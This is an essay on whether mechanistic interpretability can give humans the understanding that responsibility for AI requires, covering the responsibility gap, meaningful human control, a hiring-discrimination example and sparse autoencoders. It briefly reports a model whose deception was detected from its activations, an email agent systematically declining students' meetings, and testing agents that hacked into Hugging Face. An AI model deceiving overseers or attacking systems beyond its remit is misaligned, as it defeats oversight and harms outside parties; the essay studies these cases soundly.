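# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Give Humans the Understanding That Responsibility for AI Requires?

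## Responsibility for systems that nobody fully understands

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, by identifying its internal parts and their causal interactions. Neural networks run today's chatbots, image classifiers and software agents, but the people who make them do not know in any detail how they work. This is a scientific problem, and some philosophers think it is also a moral one, because they believe a human can be responsible for what an AI system does only if some human properly understands the system. If these philosophers are right, interpretability research might supply the understanding that responsibility for AI requires, as well as helping engineers find faults. Whether it can do this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, depends partly on what such networks are and partly on what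 responsibility requires of the people involved with them.

### How a neural network comes about

An ordinary program consists of instructions that somebody wrote. A neural network also contains instructions, but they specify only arithmetic, such as multiplying and adding numbers. The network's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of stored numbers that nobody wrote.

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which takes in several numbers and puts out one. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3, and its weights for them are 0.5, −1 and 0.2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. A simple function then converts the sum into the output, called the neuron's activation. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation here is 0.6. Other inputs can produce a different activation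 from the same weights. Each activation becomes an input to further neurons, and the last layer produces the network's answer, such as a prediction of the next word in a text.

Training sets the weights. Developers choose the data, the architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect) and the training objective, a formula that scores how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The weights start more or less random. Suppose the neuron above should have produced 1 instead of 0.6. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates which direction to shift each weight to reduce the error, then shifts it a little. For a single neuron, the shift is proportional to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.05, each weight shifts by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 times its input. The weights become 0.54, −0.98 and 0.26, and the same inputs now give 0.88. Training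 a large model repeats such adjustments to billions of weights over an enormous number of examples, and nobody chooses the value of an individual weight for the effect it will have.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it more pointedly, stating that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." This metaphor could understate developers' influence. They can, for example, keep hazardous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. But developers can choose the training data without knowing what the model learned from it.

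The developers of a finished network can print every weight and record every activation, but they cannot explain what all those numbers do together.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, drew a moral conclusion from this early on, when the learning machines available were adaptive elevators and robot pets. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely how to act on them. With ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who has that control, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine on those terms accepts responsibility for the result. For example, someone who burns down the house with a properly working candle is to blame for the fire. If the machine departs from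 its specification, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since installation and that nobody could have predicted what it would do at that moment. A mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum does not help, because the system can still make errors before then. Matthias argues that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out a particular mistake, and so does not settle who is responsible for it.

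Matthias calls cases like this the responsibility gap. A machine causes harm that it seems someone should answer for, but no human had enough control over the machine to be responsible for it. Societies already tolerate some harms that are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and everyone shares the cost. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such harms more common, because people will not give up machines that can do what simpler programs cannot. Societies would then have to accept more and more harm that nobody answers for, or blame people for what they could not control.

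This argument combines two different obstacles to control. The machine keeps learning on the job, and neural networks are "black boxes". Matthias holds that their trainers can test and observe them but cannot inspect the information stored inside or check what is missing from it. If developers freeze a language model's weights before release, the elevator maker's excuse is much weaker, because the model that causes the harm has the same weights as the one they tested. But the model is still opaque, which Matthias attributed to the architecture of neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are in effect betting that he was wrong about this.

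### Meaningful human control

The debate over lethal autonomous weapons offers a more exact statement of what the humans would have to know. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) recounts that the usual response to ethical worries about these weapons was to keep a person "in the loop." That requirement is easy to satisfy and may achieve very little, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop. Participants in the debate therefore began to ask for *meaningful* human control, mostly without saying what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave an account of it by adapting a theory of human responsibility.

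John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory centers on guidance control. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) illustrates it with a driver who wants to turn right and steers to the right. Unknown to the driver, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right whatever the driver did. The driver still guided the car to the right in the normal way, and Fischer considers that enough control for responsibility, because what counts is how the action actually came about. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza 1998) sets two requirements on this. The "mechanism" behind the action, such as ordinary deliberation, must respond to reasons, so that the person would recognize good reasons to act differently and would act on them in a suitable range of cases. Severe phobias and potent drugs can undermine this responsiveness. The mechanism must also be the person's own, a requirement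 that brainwashing undermines.

People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This involves seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin, because they knowingly relied on a random procedure.

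They add that an autonomous machine counts as part of the mechanism through which people act. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires the machine's behavior to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and with the facts that bear on those reasons. These humans can be designers or legislators rather than operators. A machine can produce good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and not in the husky pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

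Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into the *tracing* condition. The term comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver is too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the driver's earlier decision to drink despite knowing they would drive home. With a machine, responsibility traces back to the people who design and deploy it, and the condition requires "proper technical and moral understanding on the part of at least one human." This person must be "in the position to understand the capabilities of the system" and the possible effects of its use. They must also be able to see that others may rightly blame them, or respond to them morally in some other way, for what the system does.

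This wording requires a person to be in a position to understand something, but not to have understood it already. More importantly, the technical part covers a system's capabilities and effects, not its internal workings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with a list, drawn up by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, of what a general should consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. The general should know its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether the staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general could learn most of this from good test reports, without anyone having examined the system's weights. So the tracing condition gives mechanistic interpretability a role only if, for some systems, knowing the mechanism is the way to find out what they can do. The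 condition also departs from its source in Fischer, who separates the control component of responsibility from the epistemic component (what the person has to know), by making knowledge a part of control.

Both conditions get harder to meet when the system is an AI agent that plans and acts on its own for long stretches. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines. But over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students asking for supervision, a pattern the head of the group would reject. Someone could understand each decision and still miss the pattern.

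### An argument in five premises

If tracing is a condition of responsibility, and if interpretability can open the black box, there seems to be a way to close at least part of Matthias's gap. Written out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Humans can be responsible for what an AI system does only if some human understands the system.
2. Researchers can identify the parts of a trained network and read what they do.
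3. An account built from those parts can be complete enough.
4. Such an account yields the knowledge that responsibility requires.
5. Some human actually holds that knowledge.

Therefore, mechanistic interpretability can give humans the understanding that responsibility for AI requires. It does not follow that anyone *is* responsible, since a system may fail to track anyone's reasons even if its makers understand it perfectly. If the premise that responsibility requires understanding is false, the other premises could all be true without affecting who must answer for AI. If that premise is true but a later one is false, the responsibility gap remains unless people can get the understanding in some other way.

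The demand for understanding rests on fairness, because it seems wrong to blame people for what they had no way of knowing. Baum and colleagues nevertheless argue that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand.

Researchers have had some success in reading a network's parts. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on language networks that found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is unclear what the readable parts are. A complete explanation looks possible in principle because developers have access to every number in the network. In practice, according to the same survey, current methods explain only a fraction of what models do, and the finer-grained ones can require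 more computing power than is practical for frontier models.

A sufficiently complete account of how a model works might reveal things that testing does not. For example, researchers detected from a model's activations a deceptive behavior that standard tests had failed to bring out. But the tracing condition requires moral as well as technical understanding, and people cannot learn which requests a model ought to refuse from an account of how it refuses them.

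Developers can employ specialists whose job is to acquire the knowledge that responsibility requires. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers increasingly use automated pipelines to analyze large models, and humans may find the results hard to inspect and verify. A database could then contain a full account of a model without anyone understanding the model any better.

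## What a responsible person has to know

The premise that responsibility for an AI system requires understanding it applies a more general idea about responsibility. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming or praising someone for an action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition concerns whether the person acted freely enough, and the epistemic condition concerns what they knew, or could reasonably have known, about the action and its consequences.

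*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who turns on a light and, because of circumstances nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbor. This one action can be described as flipping a switch, turning on a light or electrocuting a neighbor. The person has no way of knowing that the last description fits, so they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. In general, people are directly responsible for an action under some description only if they are in a position to know that the description is true of it. Someone who could easily have known but did not look therefore cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

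The condition requires slightly less than knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers tend to analyze awareness and foresight as true belief. A developer who correctly believes that a product is dangerous, but on thin evidence, cannot plead ignorance after releasing it. Some philosophers also dispute whether the condition is a separate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list philosophers who treat it as part of the control condition, and a few who deny that responsibility has any distinctive epistemic condition. If those few are right, the usual reason for demanding that somebody understand AI systems no longer holds.

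### Four kinds of knowledge

Baum and colleagues' main example is Herbert, a human resources manager who is filling a senior post. A hiring system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, and Herbert follows the advice. He does not know that the system ranked her low because of her race and gender. Herbert is plainly responsible for rejecting April, but it is much less clear that he is responsible for discriminating against her.

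*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) lists what contemporary philosophers say a responsible person must be aware of: the action, its consequences, its moral significance and, according to some, the alternatives. Aristotle's list also includes the instrument. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected the instrument, and that it matters a great deal when it is a neural network. If a judge bases a sentence on a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending without knowing how the computer arrived at it, the judge in a sense does not know what they are doing.

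For someone who uses or makes an AI system, these requirements amount to four kinds of knowledge. *Foresight* is knowing what the system is likely to do. Herbert would have it if he knew that the system tends to rank Black women below equally qualified applicants. Knowing the *grounds* means knowing why the system did a particular thing, such as ranking April low. Knowing the *limits* means knowing where the system fails. It might be unreliable for senior posts because its training data contained few women who held them. Knowing the *moral significance* means understanding what is at stake and one's own part in it. Herbert has to understand that rejecting April for her race would wrong her, and that he would be the one doing it.

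A person can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Herbert could learn from statistics on past rankings that the system is biased without learning whether the bias affected April. He could also know exactly why the system ranked her low and see nothing wrong with that reason. Interpretability research could at best supply foresight, grounds and limits.

### The argument for giving Herbert reasons

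Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert needs grounds in particular. Their argument has six steps:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who can properly be blamed for it.
2. If an AI system makes the decision alone, there is often no such person.
3. A human should therefore often make the final decision, with the system only giving advice.
4. That human is responsible for wronging someone only if they are in a position to know that this is what the decision does.
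5. Without an explanation of the system's advice, they are often not in that position.
6. An explanation in terms of reasons is often the best way to put them there.

They defend the first step by appealing to incentives and to justice. Herbert will take more care if others can blame him. April has a claim that the victim of a natural disaster lacks, because many people helped set up and use the system that harmed her.

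The second step needs more defense, since the developers of a fully automated system, or the managers who bought it, might seem obvious people to blame. Baum and colleagues raise three difficulties with blaming them. First, so many people contribute to such a system that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Second, a well-tested system can still go wrong when a case combines features in an unusual way, and developers often lack the data to test for bias, for example because applicants do not state their sexual orientation. Third, the system may be the least biased one anybody could have built, in which case its makers did nothing wrong by building it.

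Two versions of Herbert's story support the fifth step. In one, a trustworthy body has accredited the system, and Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased. He cannot know that he is discriminating unless he learns what the ranking depended on. Even an indirect clue would help. If he learned that the system gave great weight to April's college, hobbies and zip code, he might notice that the college is historically Black and check how the system rates similar applicants.

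In the other version, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the system did not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so he does not know whether following the system would wrong April or ignoring it would harm the company. Whatever he decides is therefore arbitrary. Such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because a system that only ever confirmed what Herbert already thought would be useless to him.

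For Baum and colleagues, a reason explanation states what information the system relied on, whether each piece counted for or against the applicant, and how strongly. This does not require the system to be aware of anything. They contrast it with a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the result. Suppose Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He still cannot tell whether the system held the bribe against her or only stopped counting the Yale degree in her favor, and he might agree with one but not the other. Other kinds of explanation could also work if Herbert interpreted them properly, so the sixth step claims only that reason explanations suit the purpose especially well.

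The fifth step is the most doubtful. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby 2023) describes such a case. A radiologist suspects that a tumor is malignant, but an AI system classifies it as benign with high confidence. The system is more accurate than the radiologist and has been right in their past disagreements, so the radiologist defers to it. The tumor is malignant, and the patient dies. The decision to defer was not arbitrary, even though the radiologist did not know why the system classified the tumor as benign. Recruiters rarely have a record like this, because they seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done. Grounds are therefore needed most where results are hard to check.

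European law sets a different standard for people in Herbert's position. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. It requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, interpret its output correctly and override it. This mostly requires foresight and knowledge of the system's limits, and good documentation could provide much of that. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

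### What needs explaining, and to whom

Coeckelbergh argues that April, as well as Herbert, has a claim to an explanation. People are responsible *for* what they do and also *to* those affected, who may reasonably ask why they did it. A banker who cannot say why they refused someone credit does not know what they are doing, and has also failed that person. Coeckelbergh wants humans to give these explanations, and wants the technology to be transparent enough that they can. People who ask for an explanation do not normally expect a complete causal history, so the banker or recruiter can select what the other person wants and needs to know.

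Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the usual demand for explainable AI serves a different person, the one who uses the machine. The explanation must go to the user because its purpose is to let a human accept, challenge or overrule the machine's decision. A map of the regions in a brain scan that led to a diagnosis may help a physician, but it would mean little to most patients. The two views are compatible if Herbert uses the system's explanation to check its advice and then gives April an answer of his own.

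But Robbins's main objection is that the demand for explanation should apply to particular decisions, not to whoever or whatever makes them. Robbins would ask a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, because hitting harms someone, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Nobody would respond to the hitting by requiring that all children be explainable. Similarly, refusing a loan needs a justification whether a person or a machine decides, while a move in a board game does not. Robbins cites a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognized 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins would judge the program by its accuracy alone, but concedes in a footnote that operators might come to treat the lack of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

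Robbins argues that machine learning should not make decisions that do need explaining. Herbert can use an explanation only if he already knows which considerations are acceptable in hiring. But if he knows them, a programmer could write them into an ordinary program, and there would be no need for machine learning.

This argument underestimates how much easier it is to recognize a bad reason than to list all the good ones. Herbert can see that race is no reason to reject April, even if he could never write down rules for judging a thousand different careers. Robbins concedes that an explanation might reveal a consideration nobody had thought of, but replies that people could then add it to the ordinary program. That is plausible for a debt-to-income ratio, but much less so for the quality of a cover letter.

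Robbins's later paper, *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), proposes that machines may describe but should leave evaluation to humans. A camera system could report that someone is alone and loitering, but a person should decide whether that is suspicious. Under this proposal, a hiring system would report that April has managed a team of ten for three years, and Herbert could check this against her application without knowing how the system extracted it. This would greatly reduce the need to understand how the system works, although a system that selects which facts to report can still influence the person's judgment.

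### Foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing an act

An explanation helps Herbert because it reaches him before he decides. It helps the people who built the system less, because they made their decisions long before it ranked April. It also does little for anyone who lets an AI agent act without asking for approval. Baum and colleagues accept that in some settings, such as self-driving cars, events move too fast for a human to receive an explanation and decide. They also accept that society may have to tolerate a responsibility gap there if the cars are much safer than human drivers.

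Taylor takes up this problem in *Is explainable AI responsible AI?* (2024). If the responsibility gap comes from people not knowing what an AI system will do, explanation techniques can close it only by improving that knowledge. Taylor finds that existing techniques are significantly limited in how far they can do this. An explanation of why the system ranked April low, for instance, may show little about how it will treat the next applicant. Taylor concludes that keeping people responsible may take different techniques in different circumstances, and perhaps new ones.

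The size of the problem depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. Baum and colleagues set a strict standard. For anyone to be responsible for a particular output, even indirectly, someone must have been able to foresee that output. Matthias was similarly strict about particular elevator failures. Perhaps few people could meet such a standard in ordinary life.

 

*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) gives the example of a driver who speeds home to watch a football match and runs someone over. The driver could not have known who would be on the road or where, but is obviously to blame. It is enough that the driver could foresee this *kind* of harm and took the risk for a poor reason. By the same standard, managers who know that hiring systems often discriminate, and who install one without checking it, are to blame when it discriminates against an applicant,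 even if they did not foresee that particular case.

This closes much of the gap, but it does not make the builders of the least biased possible system blameworthy. They may have foreseen that it would occasionally discriminate and done everything they could to prevent it. If so, they are blameless because of the care they took, and knowing more about the system would change that only if it showed them a way to do better.

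In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Someone could foresee that poorly contained hacking agents might attack outside systems, even without knowing which agent would do it or what computation inside that agent would lead to the attack.

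### Culpable ignorance

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that culpably worsens one's own knowledge a "benighting act". In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang and colleagues apply the term to opaque medical systems. A hospital that adopts such a system gives up some insight into how its diagnoses are reached and what errors they may contain, but a hospital that refuses remains subject to human bias and error. Lang and colleagues conclude that clinicians will be culpably ignorant of something whatever they choose. This seems too harsh, because if every option leaves a clinician ignorant of something important, the ignorance alone can hardly be a fault. Blame should depend on whether they chose sensibly and took the available precautions.

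In Baum and colleagues' account, Herbert is blameless because he had good reason to trust the accreditation. Suppose instead that the vendor had sent him a report on the system's bias and he never opened it. He would have been just as ignorant when he rejected April, but he would be responsible for discriminating against her, because he should have found out. If Herbert had never learned that hiring systems can discriminate, the fault might lie with whoever failed to train him.

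People can also be at fault when no explanation of the system was available. Suppose the company's directors knew that nobody could explain the system's rankings but used it for senior appointments anyway, without testing it or monitoring the results. They did not know that it was biased, but they were aware of their ignorance. They cannot blame the system, just as someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it.

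So humans can sometimes be responsible for an AI system that no human understands. Requiring understanding is less defensible than requiring that, to be to blame for what the system does, people either had the relevant knowledge or were at fault for lacking it or for going ahead without it. What people ought to have found out depends on what they could have found out, so interpretability research can also affect blame by making more discoverable. If researchers develop a cheap and reliable way to detect bias inside a hiring system, a company that does not use it will have a weaker excuse than it has today, even if its managers understand the system no better.

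### Responsibility without understanding

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI, if anything, produces too much responsibility. Kiener means responsibility as answerability, which is when others can rightly ask a person to account for what happened. Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. They need not have been at fault or able to foresee the particular harm.

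The model for this is Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with the driver. They are entitled to an answer, even if it is only that the driver took every care and is sorry. Giubilini recounts Kiener's contrasting case of someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it. This person owes no answer, because nobody has a general obligation to guard against vases behind doors.

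Kiener supports the view with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, but did not, now have reason to take them tomorrow. Likewise, a driver who aimed to avoid hitting anyone, but failed, has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, not as a proof.

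With AI, many people meet both requirements. Kiener imagines a self-driving car that speeds up when its software, written by Carol, mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tires that grip poorly on wet surfaces. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and safety consultants whose work contributed. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance". In practice, nobody can hold all these people to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

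On this view, Herbert and the system's makers all owe April an answer, even if none of them could have known about the bias. But Baum and colleagues think that April should also be able to resent someone for the discrimination and call for sanctions, and that a person who merely answers for it may not be a proper target for either. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why anyone would still need to blame them, unless their answers reveal a fault. Whether answers alone would satisfy April depends on the purpose of blame, which better knowledge of AI systems will not settle.

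Others deny that there is a gap without relying on a new kind of responsibility. Lang and colleagues, who disagree with them, describe two groups. The first appeals to accepted standards. On this view, if a cancer test is right 97.5% of the time and the medical profession accepts that rate, a misdiagnosis within the margin of error wrongs nobody. The second holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result, so a hospital that has a computer allocate scarce resources by lottery is as responsible for the outcome as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. Neither group requires anyone to know how the system works. Alex London, whom Lang and colleagues cite, points out that doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that developers of opaque systems used in science can be epistemically responsible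 for the systems' processing, and that some uncertainty about scientific conclusions is unavoidable even when humans do all the work.

The law can hold people liable without requiring any understanding. Under strict liability, a court can order people to pay compensation, or even punish them, for what they did regardless of what they knew or intended. Kiener stresses that answerability is different, because the lorry driver can avoid blame by showing that they took care, while care is no defence under strict liability. Baum and colleagues suggest that the law could make a self-driving car's registered keeper compensate victims for the damage it does even if nobody is morally responsible.

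### How much each standard demands

Strict liability requires no knowledge of the system, and answerability requires only that a person had a duty to guard against the type of harm that occurred. Blame for culpable ignorance requires a little more: the person must have been able to find out about the danger, or have known that they were taking a risk they did not understand. Test results and past incidents are often enough to meet this condition, and to let a person foresee a kind of harm. The AI Act also requires overseers to know a system's limits, which takes more thorough testing, and perhaps some knowledge of the mechanism where tests cannot cover the situations that matter.

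Coeckelbergh and Baum and colleagues both ask for grounds, which test results alone do not provide. Coeckelbergh's standard is more flexible, because the explanation has to satisfy the person who asks for it. Baum and colleagues want Herbert to know which considerations influenced the system, and how much each one weighed, before he acts on its advice. Foreseeing every output would be harder still, and perhaps impossible for a system that meets new situations every day, but even that standard concerns what the system does. None of these views requires anyone to know what every part of a network contributes, so a mechanistic explanation is worth seeking for this purpose only if it supplies foresight, grounds or limits that people cannot get more easily in some other way.

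## What a mechanistic explanation of a neural network consists of

Philosophers of science call an explanation mechanistic if it shows how a system's behavior results from what its parts do and how they fit together. For example, a heart pumps blood because its muscular walls squeeze the chambers while its valves let blood leave in only one direction. The arrangement of the parts matters, since the same valves turned around would block the flow. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that such explanations help people intervene in a system. A surgeon who understands the valves, for instance, knows what to repair when blood flows backward.

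*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how scientists usually find a mechanism. They split the system's task into smaller tasks (decomposition) and look for the part that performs each one (localization). They may then build a working model from those parts to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). Each part can have its own mechanism, so a biologist can go from the heart to its muscle cells and then to the proteins inside them. The search stops at parts that scientists in the field consider simple enough.

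A neural network is a mathematical function that many kinds of computer could run, so an account of how it works can leave out the hardware. Some philosophers hold that a full mechanistic explanation must include the physical parts. Rabiza accepts that by this standard such an account is only a "mechanism sketch", but replies that the physical details rarely matter to why an algorithm succeeded or failed. That seems right for questions of responsibility. For example, whether Herbert's hiring system ranked April low because of her race does not depend on which chips it ran on.

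### Four requirements

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use a definition they had developed for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under this definition, an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the neural network and not the product built around it. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may also search the web, run programs or combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that model-level explanations may not be enough to understand such a complicated system. This matters for an agent like the one that declined meetings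 with students, because the objectionable pattern emerged over a week and did not appear in any single run of the model.

*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that really exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, the explanation gives a cause and an effect, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. An explanation of a network must refer to features that the network computes with, even if other concepts would be easier to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for this from Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the model performs worse without that information, and inserting the pattern can make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it.

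A *causal-mechanistic* explanation leads step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because heat makes its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. The law "All metals expand when heated" covers the rod but leaves out these steps. Correlations do not qualify either. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, but neither causes the other.

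*Falsifiable* means that the explanation makes predictions that a test could contradict.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Suppose one student works out 25 × 16 by long multiplication and another by noticing that it equals 100 × 4. Both get 400, but a description of the first student's method would be false of the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviorally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. To check explanatory faithfulness, researchers would compare the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer with the model's actual activations, over a chosen set of inputs.

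The difference has caused trouble in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two research teams studying the same algorithmic task produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

Researchers have no known correct explanation to check against in such cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely instead on an argument philosophers use to defend belief in electrons: it would be a miracle if a theory predicted so much correctly and were far from the truth. An explanation that predicts the activations at every layer, and what happens when someone interferes with them, is therefore probably close to right. How much this proves depends on how demanding the tests are, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak.

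They also believe that each network has one correct explanation. Williams and colleagues doubt this. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these divisions is the only correct one. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or detect deception. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because an explanation at any level of detail can be false. For responsibility, the right level is whichever one provides foresight, grounds or limits.

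### Why safety might require it

Most tools for explaining AI are narrower than this. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple formula to a classifier's behavior around a single case to show which parts of the input mattered most. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, grant that such tools are useful but argue that safety also requires knowing a system's functional organization, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behavior in general. People need this knowledge to anticipate what the system will do in situations nobody has tried. Testing alone cannot provide it, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

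Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be deadly. They say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness, and that highlighting the label as the important part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

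Once somebody has thought of the label, though, they can test for the problem with a pen and a piece of paper. Knowing the mechanism gives people a reason to try that test and others like it. This is valuable because nobody can test for a weakness they have not imagined, so mechanistic explanation and testing work best together.

Kästner and Crook's main evidence that such explanations are possible comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit in its first five layers that detects curves. Early neurons respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last combine those into full curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm can be described in a few English sentences. To test their account, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow that algorithm. The new circuit responded to images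 much as the original did, which would have been unlikely if the account were wrong.

Detecting curves is only a small part of classifying images, however, and Kästner and Crook want to understand how whole systems work. The case shows that researchers can describe a mechanism in a trained network, but not that they can describe a whole network. Kästner and Crook also accept that this research takes so much time, money and skill that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

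### From activations to features

Researchers study language models in a similar way, but they rarely use neurons as the parts. Today's language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a list of numbers for each token of the text. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process the information at each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to these numbers, and the model calculates its prediction from the final values.

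The first step is to run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations. In a 2023 study that Rabiza summarizes, researchers at Anthropic recorded a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, which gave them a list of 512 numbers for each of 8 billion data points. Single neurons often have several unrelated roles, perhaps because the model represents more features than it has neurons. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

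Call the recorded list x. The first half of the autoencoder calculates from x how active each of its n features is, which gives the feature activations a₁ to aₙ. None of these can be negative. The second half stores a direction for each feature, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as x. It multiplies every direction by the activation of its feature and adds the results together to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In the standard version, training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the recorded lists:

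‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in x and its counterpart in x̂. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active or as they activate more strongly. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the reconstruction error.

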